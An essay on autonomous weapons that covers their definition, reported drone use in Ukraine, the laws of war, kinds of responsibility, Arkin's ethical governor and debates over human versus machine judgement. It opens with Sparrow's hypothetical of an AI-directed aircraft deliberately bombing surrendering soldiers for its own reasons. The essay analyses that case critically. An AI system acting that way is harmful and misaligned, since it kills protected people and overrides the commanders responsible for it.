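# Human and machine judgement in lethal decisions, and who answers for autonomous weapons

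## Autonomous weapons, lethal decisions and the meanings of responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the mid-2000s philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have disputed whether armies may use such weapons to kill, and who should answer when one of them kills wrongly. Much of the philosophical dispute goes back to one imagined case in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). In it, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender.

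In Sparrow's scenario, the aircraft attacks with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps guarding the prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whether the machine, the people who programmed it, the officer who sent it, or nobody should stand trial. He finds serious difficulties with every answer and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

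Unlike any weapon in service, the aircraft in this story has something like beliefs and motives. Sparrow accepted that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons, which steer themselves to a target after launch, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He worried about machines that learn, revise their own aims and so become hard to predict. Much of the continuing debate is about whether a much simpler machine can create the same difficulty.

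### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a weapon that a person activates, after which sensor readings trigger an attack whenever something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person the weapon will strike. The definition includes weapons without artificial intelligence, such as landmines.

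The Harpy is an Israeli munition that attacks radars. As the lawyer Aurel Sari describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

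Three other kinds of system often get the same label and should not:

- With a remotely controlled drone, a person picks the target and flies the aircraft to it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, has a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier doing this with a P1-SUN interceptor drone.
- A guided missile such as the American Javelin steers itself, but towards a vehicle that the gunner chose before firing.
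- A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who makes the formal decision to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System is one. The human's approval can be thin, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias.

A weapon can still count as autonomous when a human supervises it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. Its commander can switch it off, but while it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself. The entry also notes that people are far less able to monitor and react than the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, which are both built to shoot down incoming projectiles.

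Diplomats have had more trouble with weapons whose targets people only partly choose. A group of government experts has debated the point for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to the United Nations transcript of its session on 4 September 2026, the chair recorded two understandings. The first was that a system should be judged by what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The second was that a weapon still fits the description of an autonomous weapon when people set only a class of targets and the system finds the members of that class. This second understanding does not cover an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have identified.

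### What armies were using in late 2026

The ICRC finds that most autonomous weapons in use attack objects, typically missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. It also finds that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are a long-standing exception to these limits, and armies have used them with far less restraint. The ICRC sees the limits loosening as armies widen the range of targets and build artificial intelligence into targeting.

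The change is easiest to see in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian attack on a filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for remote steering. They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a filling station, where the drone picks a final target that its makers have trained it to recognise, such as propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, that is, a person controlling the final choice of target.

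The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage in the published photographs is from other drones in the attack. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but they reveal little about what it was choosing between, so we have to rely on the Ukrainian experts' reading of its code for that. The definition is also hard to apply here, because if the target was the filling station, a person chose it and the drone chose only where to hit it, whereas if the target was the tanks, the drone selected them. Since the drone determined which object to strike, it seems right to count it as an autonomous weapon, though a fairly modest one.

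Attacks of this kind remained unusual. Meduza also reports that both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only to keep a drone on a target its operator had already chosen, though each was testing drones that choose their own targets. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) found dozens of Ukrainian units flying the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which it calls autonomous, but that label alone does not show whether the operator or the drone picks the target. In late November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), cited activists who said that armed drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. The UN talks ended with no commitment to binding rules.

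### The stages of a lethal decision

The decision to kill with an autonomous weapon is spread over many people and years, although people speak of it as if someone made it at one moment. The table lists the usual stages. Real programmes loop back through them, and software updates can reopen the early ones after a weapon has entered service.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Officials and engineers set the weapon's purpose, its types of target and the reliability it must reach | Defence officials, military buyers, company managers, engineers |
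| Training | Engineers write the rules or choose the examples from which the software learns | Programmers, data labellers, machine-learning engineers |
| Testing | Evaluators measure performance and lawyers review whether forces could use the weapon lawfully | Test engineers, military evaluators, lawyers |
| Authorisation | Leaders approve the weapon for service and set limits on its use | Ministers, senior commanders, legal advisers |
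| Deployment | A commander chooses the area, the time and the duration, and someone activates the weapon | Field commanders, operators |
| Target selection | The weapon matches a particular object or person to its target profile | No one directly; sometimes a supervisor watches |
| Attack | The weapon applies force or breaks off | No one directly; sometimes a supervisor can cancel |

"Designers" here means everyone who specifies, programs, trains and tests the weapon. They work with a tolerance level and a decision threshold, which are easy to confuse. The tolerance level is how reliable the weapon must be, and in what conditions. An army might require, for example, that 99 of every 100 objects the weapon attacks in daylight and clear weather be military vehicles. The decision threshold is the confidence the system must reach before it treats something as a target. Raising it from 0.8 to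 0.95 will usually make the weapon attack fewer wrong objects but miss more real targets. A weapon can apply its threshold exactly and still fall short of its tolerance level, because in fog, or in a city unlike any in its training data, identifications made with a reported confidence of 0.95 may be correct much less than 95 per cent of the time.

Sari uses the Harpy to show how people and machines divide the work of targeting. Before launch, people have classified active hostile radars as lawful targets, assembled a library of radar signals and set how closely a detected signal must match it. After launch, the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and selects which emitter to hit. The machine does a larger share of the work with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like, because it must rely on visible features as proxies for the legally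 relevant ones.

The ICRC resists calling any of this a machine's decision, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The ICRC is right about the launch, but this leaves open who, if anyone, chose the particular thing the weapon struck.

### The rules of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, limits how wars may be fought. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate.

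Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. It also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so even a lawful target may be off limits because of the civilians nearby. To put these two rules into practice, attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check what they are about to hit, and must choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as they can. The check must cover the particular object as well as the type of target. In Sari's example, rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something still has to establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

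The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated. In its view, users must therefore satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its period of operation, will be lawful. It considers this possible only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found, so part of the duty falls due after activation, when only the machine is there to carry it out. A strict ban on leaving legal assessments to machines would then make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw. Sari seems right that something has to do the checking after launch. But he agrees with the ICRC that the law places its obligations on human beings, so people still hold the duty when a machine does the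 checking.

Sparrow's column of soldiers shows why timing matters. The soldiers may have been lawful targets when the aircraft was launched, but they had surrendered by the time it arrived, so the law protected them. A target profile built from the shape and heat of a marching column would have matched them equally well before and after the surrender.

### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the bombing?" can mean at least five things.

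Someone or something is causally responsible if it helped to bring the deaths about. This includes a mechanic who fuelled the aircraft and a gust of wind that carried a bomb off course, so causal responsibility alone is not enough to establish blame. A person is morally responsible if it is fair to blame them. Criminal responsibility requires a court to find that the accused committed a defined crime with the mental state it requires, such as intent or knowledge. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Civil responsibility means owing compensation, which a manufacturer may owe for a defective product without having committed a crime. State responsibility means that a country must make reparation for its armed forces' breaches of international law, whether or not any individual is guilty.

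Writers on autonomous weapons often conflate two kinds of gap. A responsibility gap occurs when a wrongful harm is done and it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible for it. An accountability gap occurs when the law offers no one to punish or sue. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a test engineer skips the trials in fog out of laziness, and the weapon later kills a family in fog. The engineer is to blame, but if no statute covers the carelessness and no court will hear the family's claim, there is an accountability gap. Now suppose that everyone took reasonable care and a statute makes the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. The family can sue, but there is a responsibility gap because nobody did anything blameworthy. If someone is to blame but can't be identified because an army lost its records, the problem is a lack of evidence rather than either kind of gap.

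Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone:

- **Control.** The person could have acted otherwise and so affected what happened. A soldier whose arm another man forces down on the trigger lacks it.
- **Knowledge.** The person knew, or should have known, what the act was likely to bring about. The second half matters a good deal for weapons, because a commander who never reads the test report cannot plead ignorance of what was in it.
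- **The capacity to act for moral reasons.** The person can understand why killing prisoners is wrong and can refrain for that reason. Small children and guard dogs lack it, whatever harm they do.

For an ordinary shooting, one soldier normally meets all three conditions. In Sparrow's aircraft example, they are divided among different parties. The officer who launched the aircraft can act for moral reasons but may not have known what it would do, the programmers had no control on the day, and the machine had both information and control but may not be something one can blame. Whether actual weapons divide the conditions in this way is disputed.

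### Two questions that people run together

Much of the public argument confuses two questions: whether people or machines make better lethal decisions, and who is responsible for the results. The first is about error rates. Suppose that in comparable operations soldiers wrongly killed civilians in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and an autonomous weapon did so in 4. These figures are invented, but similar real ones would be a weighty reason to prefer the weapon. They would not establish who should answer to the families of the people killed in those four attacks. Conversely, it could be clear who was to blame for the errors of a weapon with a dreadful record, if its makers knew of the defect and sold it anyway.

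Designers and commanders know, or ought to know, a weapon's test results and past errors when they send it out, so a record of mistakes can make them culpable for an accident that would otherwise be excusable. Still, autonomous weapons might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers would, even if nobody could be held responsible for those deaths.

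## The case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Some people who want fewer civilians to die in war think autonomous weapons could help. The best known is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he accepts that no robot will behave perfectly in battle, but argues that robots could come to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and that civilians would benefit.

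Arkin begins with the reasons soldiers commit war crimes. Heavy losses make troops want revenge. Officers are replaced too often to lead well, and some give orders so vague that soldiers read them as permission to break the law. The troops may be very young, badly trained or too few for the job. They may learn degrading names for the enemy, be unable to tell the enemy from civilians, or be pressed by their superiors for a high body count. He also lists frustration and the pleasure some people take in the power to kill. He then cites survey evidence of misconduct by US troops in Iraq and concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law in such conditions, even with training.

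A robot would be free of much of this. It need not protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can wait or move closer and risk destruction, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger and need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already expects, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could carry radar that sees through walls and combine reports from many sources faster than any person. It could also record crimes by the soldiers beside it, and its presence might deter some crimes.

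Arkin's remedies address only some of the causes he lists. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove fear, revenge and pleasure in killing, but vague orders, weak leadership and pressure for a body count come from the army and would remain. An officer who needs to report more enemy dead could give a robot a broader target profile or a lower decision threshold, and the robot would apply it without the moral reluctance a soldier might feel. A robot also doesn't need to be armed to record crimes.

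Arkin himself hedges the proposal heavily. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he writes that there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they did outperform soldiers, but he expects that to happen "not soon and not easily". He also backs a moratorium in the paper until such weapons meet international standards. In a later exchange in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he limits their use to intense wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. On such missions a robot would need only what he calls bounded morality, meaning good conduct in the situations it was built for.

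### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also built a prototype of the component that would have to keep a robot within the law. He named it the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it works like this:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack on something its sensors have found.
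2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". One of them is that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, measured against a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing those takes special permission with two keys. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may open fire, and vary with the mission. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one it was.
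4. It looks for an obligation, which is an instruction to attack this kind of target. Without one, the robot holds fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A table sets how much harm is acceptable for a target of a given importance. If every option exceeds that limit, the governor blocks the attack.

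Formally, let *c* be the robot's certainty about the target and *τ* the threshold. Let *h* be the expected civilian harm of the best option and *H*(*n*) the most harm the table allows for a target of importance *n*. By default, the robot does not fire. It may attack only if *c* ≥ *τ*, no prohibition is true, at least one obligation is true, and *h* ≤ *H*(*n*). In a paper for a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin stresses that the obligation must come from a human commander.

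Arkin and two colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one trial, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building and selected one that spared both, though the people in the taxi might have died.

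The trials tested only the logic. The researchers assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately, and they made up the blast radii and the limits on harm. If a drone mistakes mourners for soldiers, each later check starts from a false statement. The cemetery rule is also cruder than the law, which does not forbid every attack on soldiers who happen to be near a monument. Here the crude rule was too restrictive, but another might be too permissive. In the UNODA paper, Arkin acknowledges that ethical rules are abstract, that their terms mean different things in different settings, and that they often conflict. He thought then that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away.

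People could also get round the governor, since the design lets an operator override a constraint. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman he hoped that sending a message to military lawyers for later review would discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use his design. A later defence of his position, *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, treats parts of the architecture as dated and asks readers to focus instead on his main point, that human combatants are unreliable.

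### The soldier whom critics imagine

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and always does what he means to do.

Heller's main example comes from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch expects the soldier to recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, whereas a machine might detect only a running figure and two armed people. Heller changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified and has recently seen a close friend killed. The boys are fifteen,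 and there is heavy fighting around them. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger or the game for an attack, or fire by reflex.

Under pressure, people fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, and Heller gathers research on how it goes wrong. One problem is anchoring, giving too much weight to whatever one learns first. Adelman and Bresnick had operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system watch aircraft appear one at a time on a screen and decide whether to attack. When an aircraft showed signs of being both friend and foe, the operators were more likely to rely on a misleading sign the earlier it appeared.

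When soldiers cannot see clearly, they rely on stereotypes. Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a series of men's faces, followed by glimpses of men holding either a gun or an ordinary object such as a drill. The cadets had to decide at once whether to shoot. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Experiments by Correll and colleagues help to explain such errors. Their participants could tell a gun from a phone or wallet equally well whatever the man's race, but needed less certainty before they shot a Black man.

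Mental overload and lack of sleep further impair soldiers' judgement. In one study, soldiers were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target wrongly after 49 minutes on a mentally demanding task. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is hard to tell how much of this obedience came from exhaustion rather than habit.

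Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tested how fear affects decisions to shoot. They made police officers highly anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or trying to surrender. The anxious officers made the wrong decision close to 20 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as calmer officers. The researchers took this to mean that the anxious officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five.

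Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes autonomous weapons, would rather spend the money on training soldiers better. Heller doubts that better training would help much. Warning people about their biases has no consistent effect, and methods that require slow reflection are of little use in a firefight. He cites a test in which naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. The experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. Telling people that they would have to answer for their decisions did reduce bias somewhat, but did not remove it.

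This evidence makes it very hard to keep assuming that soldiers are clear-headed. It does not provide a rate of wrongful attacks to compare with a machine's, because most of the studies measure how much people's performance declines under strain in an exercise.

Heller thinks designers' biases will affect a weapon less than one might expect, because designers and the officers who activate it have time to deliberate away from the fighting. He therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand that a weapon can carry out its task lawfully. He expects the usual alternative, human control during the attack, to suffer from the soldier's weaknesses and from the added problems of human-machine teams. He is right that people think better with time, but a designer's mistake, unlike a soldier's, goes into every copy of the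 weapon.

### How far the law turns on visible signs

Many critics believe that obeying the laws of war requires an understanding that only people have, because they think telling a fighter from a civilian means grasping what a person intends. If they are right, a machine's freedom from fear would do little to help it obey the law.

Heller replies that the law mostly depends on what people can be seen to do. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when he is asleep. One who secretly wants to surrender remains a target until he shows it in a recognised way, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands. A ship's crew surrenders by ceasing fire and lowering its flag. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Much of what counts as taking part, such as shooting at the enemy or carrying ammunition to the front line, is visible and counts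 whatever the motive. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an answer to his critics two years later. He adds that soldiers need it too, because people are bad at reading one another's minds.

Sparrow had objected, in a passage that Heller quotes, that the signals of surrender differ between countries and kinds of unit, so that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Heller's reading of the law is stronger, because an unexpressed wish to surrender gives no legal protection. But the weapon must still be able to detect surrender when it is expressed. A munition like the Harpy, which looks for radar emissions, cannot detect a white flag. A weapon with cameras might, if it has been designed to recognise surrender and the man with his hands up is not hidden by smoke or a wall.

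Heller concedes that a soldier would understand the toy-gun scene better than a machine if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing as plain as "toy". He also accepts that machines will struggle with proportionality in some settings. Software can estimate how many civilians a strike will harm, but the strike's military advantage changes as the battle unfolds. The two have no common unit, and nobody has a formula for weighing a town's vital infrastructure against one tank and the four soldiers in it.

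He answers that soldiers are no better at this. He adds that the problem hardly arises where there are no civilians, or where a target is so valuable that only massive harm would be excessive. His point about places without civilians is good, but his claim about soldiers is weaker because it rests largely on the vagueness of the rule and on doubts among military lawyers. Even if soldiers weigh lives badly, that does not show that a machine can weigh them at all.

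### "At least as well as" soldiers

Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only when the weapon can comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state bears the burden of showing this. He thinks autonomous weapons may outperform people in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close fighting in crowded cities this may take decades or never happen. In the 2023 article, he also argues that if a weapon would spare more civilians than soldiers would, the legal duty to take constant care of civilians would require a state that had the weapon to use it.

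The comparison depends on whether the soldiers are exhausted recruits or rested professionals with good sensors and orders to hold fire when in doubt. It also depends on whether one counts wrongful attacks as a share of all attacks or in total. In the invented figures from the previous section, soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and a weapon does so in 4. If the weapon is cheap enough that the army launches 3,000 attacks with it instead of 1,000 with soldiers, there will be 12 wrongful attacks instead of 10, so the war will be more dangerous for civilians even though each attack is safer.

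Heller points to Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and he warns states not to leave that judgement to manufacturers. But under Article 36 the state reviews its own weapon, so it decides whether it has met its own burden of proof.

### From human error to machine success

Even if the psychological studies are all sound, autonomous weapons could still be worse than soldiers. A machine that never panics may still mistake a sickle for a rifle. Meeting Heller's standard requires measuring how often machines and soldiers err at the same task in the same conditions.

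Heller offers much less evidence about the machines. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a security product called PatScan that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Machine vision has improved since then, but the bigger problem is that neither setting resembles a battlefield. The first system sorted photographs of goods for sale, which are not hidden or camouflaged, and PatScan was built to watch people walk through doorways.

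Even a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people in a district carry guns, and that the detector is equally accurate for the armed and the unarmed. It will flag 19 of the 20 armed people and 49 of the 980 unarmed ones, so nearly three-quarters of those it flags will have no gun. Ignoring how rare something is, known as base-rate neglect, is one of the human biases Heller lists. Designers who set a decision threshold without allowing for how few people are armed would build the same bias into the weapon.

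In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of soldiers and machines, and proposed a way to make one. For each rule, researchers would list the mental tasks that obeying it requires. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now, estimate how far each could improve, and work out in which situations each would do better.

Their more difficult example is a real incident from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. They mistook the sickles for guns, and they mistook the group for men because nobody was wearing a headscarf. The women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. To avoid the error, a soldier or a machine would have had to recognise that the clothes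 were civilian, that nobody wore a military emblem, that the group was cutting grass rather than digging positions, and that the objects were tools.

The case supports Heller's view of the law, since all these facts were visible. It also supports his view of soldiers, because expectation caused much of the harm. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that they can only guess how a machine would have done. They think machines have the advantage in observation but still have trouble recognising objects in many settings. Machine judgement also seems to lag behind human judgement, though they stress that soldiers may be no better at the kind of judgement that distinction requires, and they leave that comparison to future research. They suggest letting weapons attack only categories of target that are lawful beyond question. That would help a great deal, provided the weapon can identify what belongs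 to the category.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a broader difficulty in a reply to Arkin. He sympathises with Arkin's motives and agrees that anyone who builds such machines should program them to behave ethically. But he finds it unclear whether they could behave better than people, and notes that people would still be in the war, committing wrongs and facing new ethical problems created by the machines. He argues that even if robots behaved better in some situations, it would not follow that wars involving them would be more ethical overall, or that arming robots is the best way to restrain soldiers.

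Arkin cannot easily answer Tonkens's point about war as a whole, because Arkin's evidence is all about conduct within a single battle. Heller strengthens the point. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, since fewer of their own soldiers would die. He adds that sparing civilians would make it easier still. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which is a fair charge of inconsistency against critics who accept those weapons but gives no reason to welcome another. Heller's evidence that training does little is relevant to Tonkens's last point but incomplete, because an army could also cut errors with better sensors, unarmed scouting robots or stricter rules on opening fire.

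### The charge of technological optimism

Three of Heller's critics, the political theorists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic and the lawyer Marta Bo, accused him of expecting too much of the technology. They doubted that designers would have good enough data to train such weapons, and Bo argued that a weapon's accuracy rate in a test may not hold in a battle where conditions are different.

Heller answers that his argument is conditional. He sets no date and promises no level of performance, and his standard will keep machines out of use if they never match soldiers. In that case, he says, he would happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He takes the worries about data and testing seriously but thinks they apply to soldiers too, since no army can rehearse every situation its troops will meet. Machines can train on far more situations because they do not eat or sleep. Exercises also cannot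 give recruits a realistic fear of death, which is not a problem in training machines because they feel no fear.

This works as a defence of the standard, because one can accept the rule "only if at least as good as soldiers" while thinking that no weapon will ever meet it. The argument about training is less convincing. Although a machine doesn't need realistic fear in training, it still needs realistic smoke, damaged buildings and enemies who have studied how to fool it, and these are hard to simulate for anyone.

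Heller has also softened his prediction. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers. By 2025 he was saying that they might eventually do so in many, but not all, situations. He still thinks optimism is the safer bet, because engineers can improve machines while soldiers' minds stay much the same. That is a reasonable view of the long-term trend, but a state that wants to use a weapon today has to show what that weapon can do.

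The two sides disagree least about weapons for narrow settings. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, although he opposes such weapons on other grounds. A weapon that hunts warships in open sea will encounter few civilians to mistake for targets, so a clean record there would be poor evidence of how it would behave in a city street.

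## The case for leaving the decision to kill with humans

Proof that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do would answer some objections to them but not others. A hypothetical case helps show which. An army is going to take a town, and it will kill 40 civilians by mistake if it uses soldiers, or 20 if it uses an autonomous weapon. Repeated trials have put these figures beyond doubt, and owning the weapon will not tempt the army into more attacks or wars. But the weapon understands nothing, including what a person is or what it means to die.

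Heller, who would allow a weapon that obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, thinks the choice is easy. In his 2025 reply to his critics, he calls it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons that would cause fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering among combatants. Sending soldiers into this town instead of the weapon means accepting 20 more deaths, and anyone who would do so has to say what justifies them.

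### Moral judgement and the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars. The blog essay *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out one such objection, that no machine can exercise moral judgement because people cannot reduce it to a complete list of principles.

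Purves and his colleagues argue mainly that rules cannot fully capture moral judgement. They draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement. Sparrow makes a related complaint about Arkin's ethical governor, the component meant to block unlawful attacks. He argues that telling murder from lawful killing requires applying ideas such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and that even a list of rules that sorted every case correctly would leave out why murder is a great evil. He adds that a robot cannot solve the problem by referring hard cases to a person, because recognising a hard moral question takes the same judgement as answering it.

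The weaker premise is that a machine would need the complete list. *Should we stop killer robots* points out that programmers can instead have a machine infer patterns from many sample cases. The essay also warns that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved, and the decade since has strengthened that warning. Purves and his colleagues could reply that a machine might reproduce people's verdicts without understanding why they are right. They mention consciousness and practical wisdom as possible requirements for such understanding, but take no firm position.

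In the town example, the argument from rules achieves little by itself. If it is a prediction that machines will choose worse than humans, the trials have refuted it. Purves and his colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes, such as misidentifying a target, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. They claim only that it would still make moral mistakes. They imagine a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who prefers the soldier must think that moral judgement matters apart from the choices it produces.

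Purves and his colleagues believe that people who kill in war should act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates, but who shoots only lawful targets in a just war. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. We would also be uneasy about sending a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. On their view, an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, and adopting such weapons would be like making it national policy to recruit sociopaths in large numbers.

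The proof about civilian deaths doesn't refute this argument, which never depended on numbers. The three philosophers claim a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but they accept that it could be outweighed if the machines did significantly better than soldiers. Halving civilian deaths looks like such a case, so the argument may not rule out weapons that achieved it. A short reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, attributes a stronger view to them, that using the weapons would be impermissible even if machines made moral decisions as well as people.

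The comparison with the racist and the sociopath also makes the argument look stronger than it is. We worry partly about what both men might do if discipline slackened, and the example of the town removes that worry. The racist also has bad reasons, whereas the weapon has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* adds that the need to preserve human life can count in favour of using the weapons. Purves and his colleagues accept that the argument has an awkward consequence. A landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They think its better record with civilians would count in its favour. Even so, it is odd that the ability to spare civilians should expose a mine to a new moral objection.

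### Respect for the person killed

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, based his objection on human dignity. The general argument, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) describe it in *Programmed to Obey*, is that a machine cannot recognise the humanity of the person it kills, so it treats that person as a mere object even if the attack is lawful. But they argue that if programmers have built a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's, especially when the soldier is firing at coordinates from a distant headquarters.

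Sparrow's argument starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that even in war, whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". An attacker must respond to something about the person, such as the fact that he is fighting. Sparrow thinks the rule of distinction rests on this relationship, because asking whether someone might be a civilian already acknowledges a right that he may have. When a machine selects the target, nobody has that relationship with the person who is killed, and in an important sense nobody has decided that he should die.

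Sparrow points out that this argument works only if the machine does the killing. If the weapon is a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does one who lays a mine or fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow therefore turns to a weaker argument, that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which he interprets as a shared belief that killing people by robot treats them "like vermin".

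Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, give the argument a firmer basis that does not depend on opinion surveys. On their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, and their enemies cannot transfer that permission to a machine. The argument still depends on the terms of an agreement that soldiers never actually made, and it is hard to see why those terms would allow a mine but forbid a more discriminating weapon.

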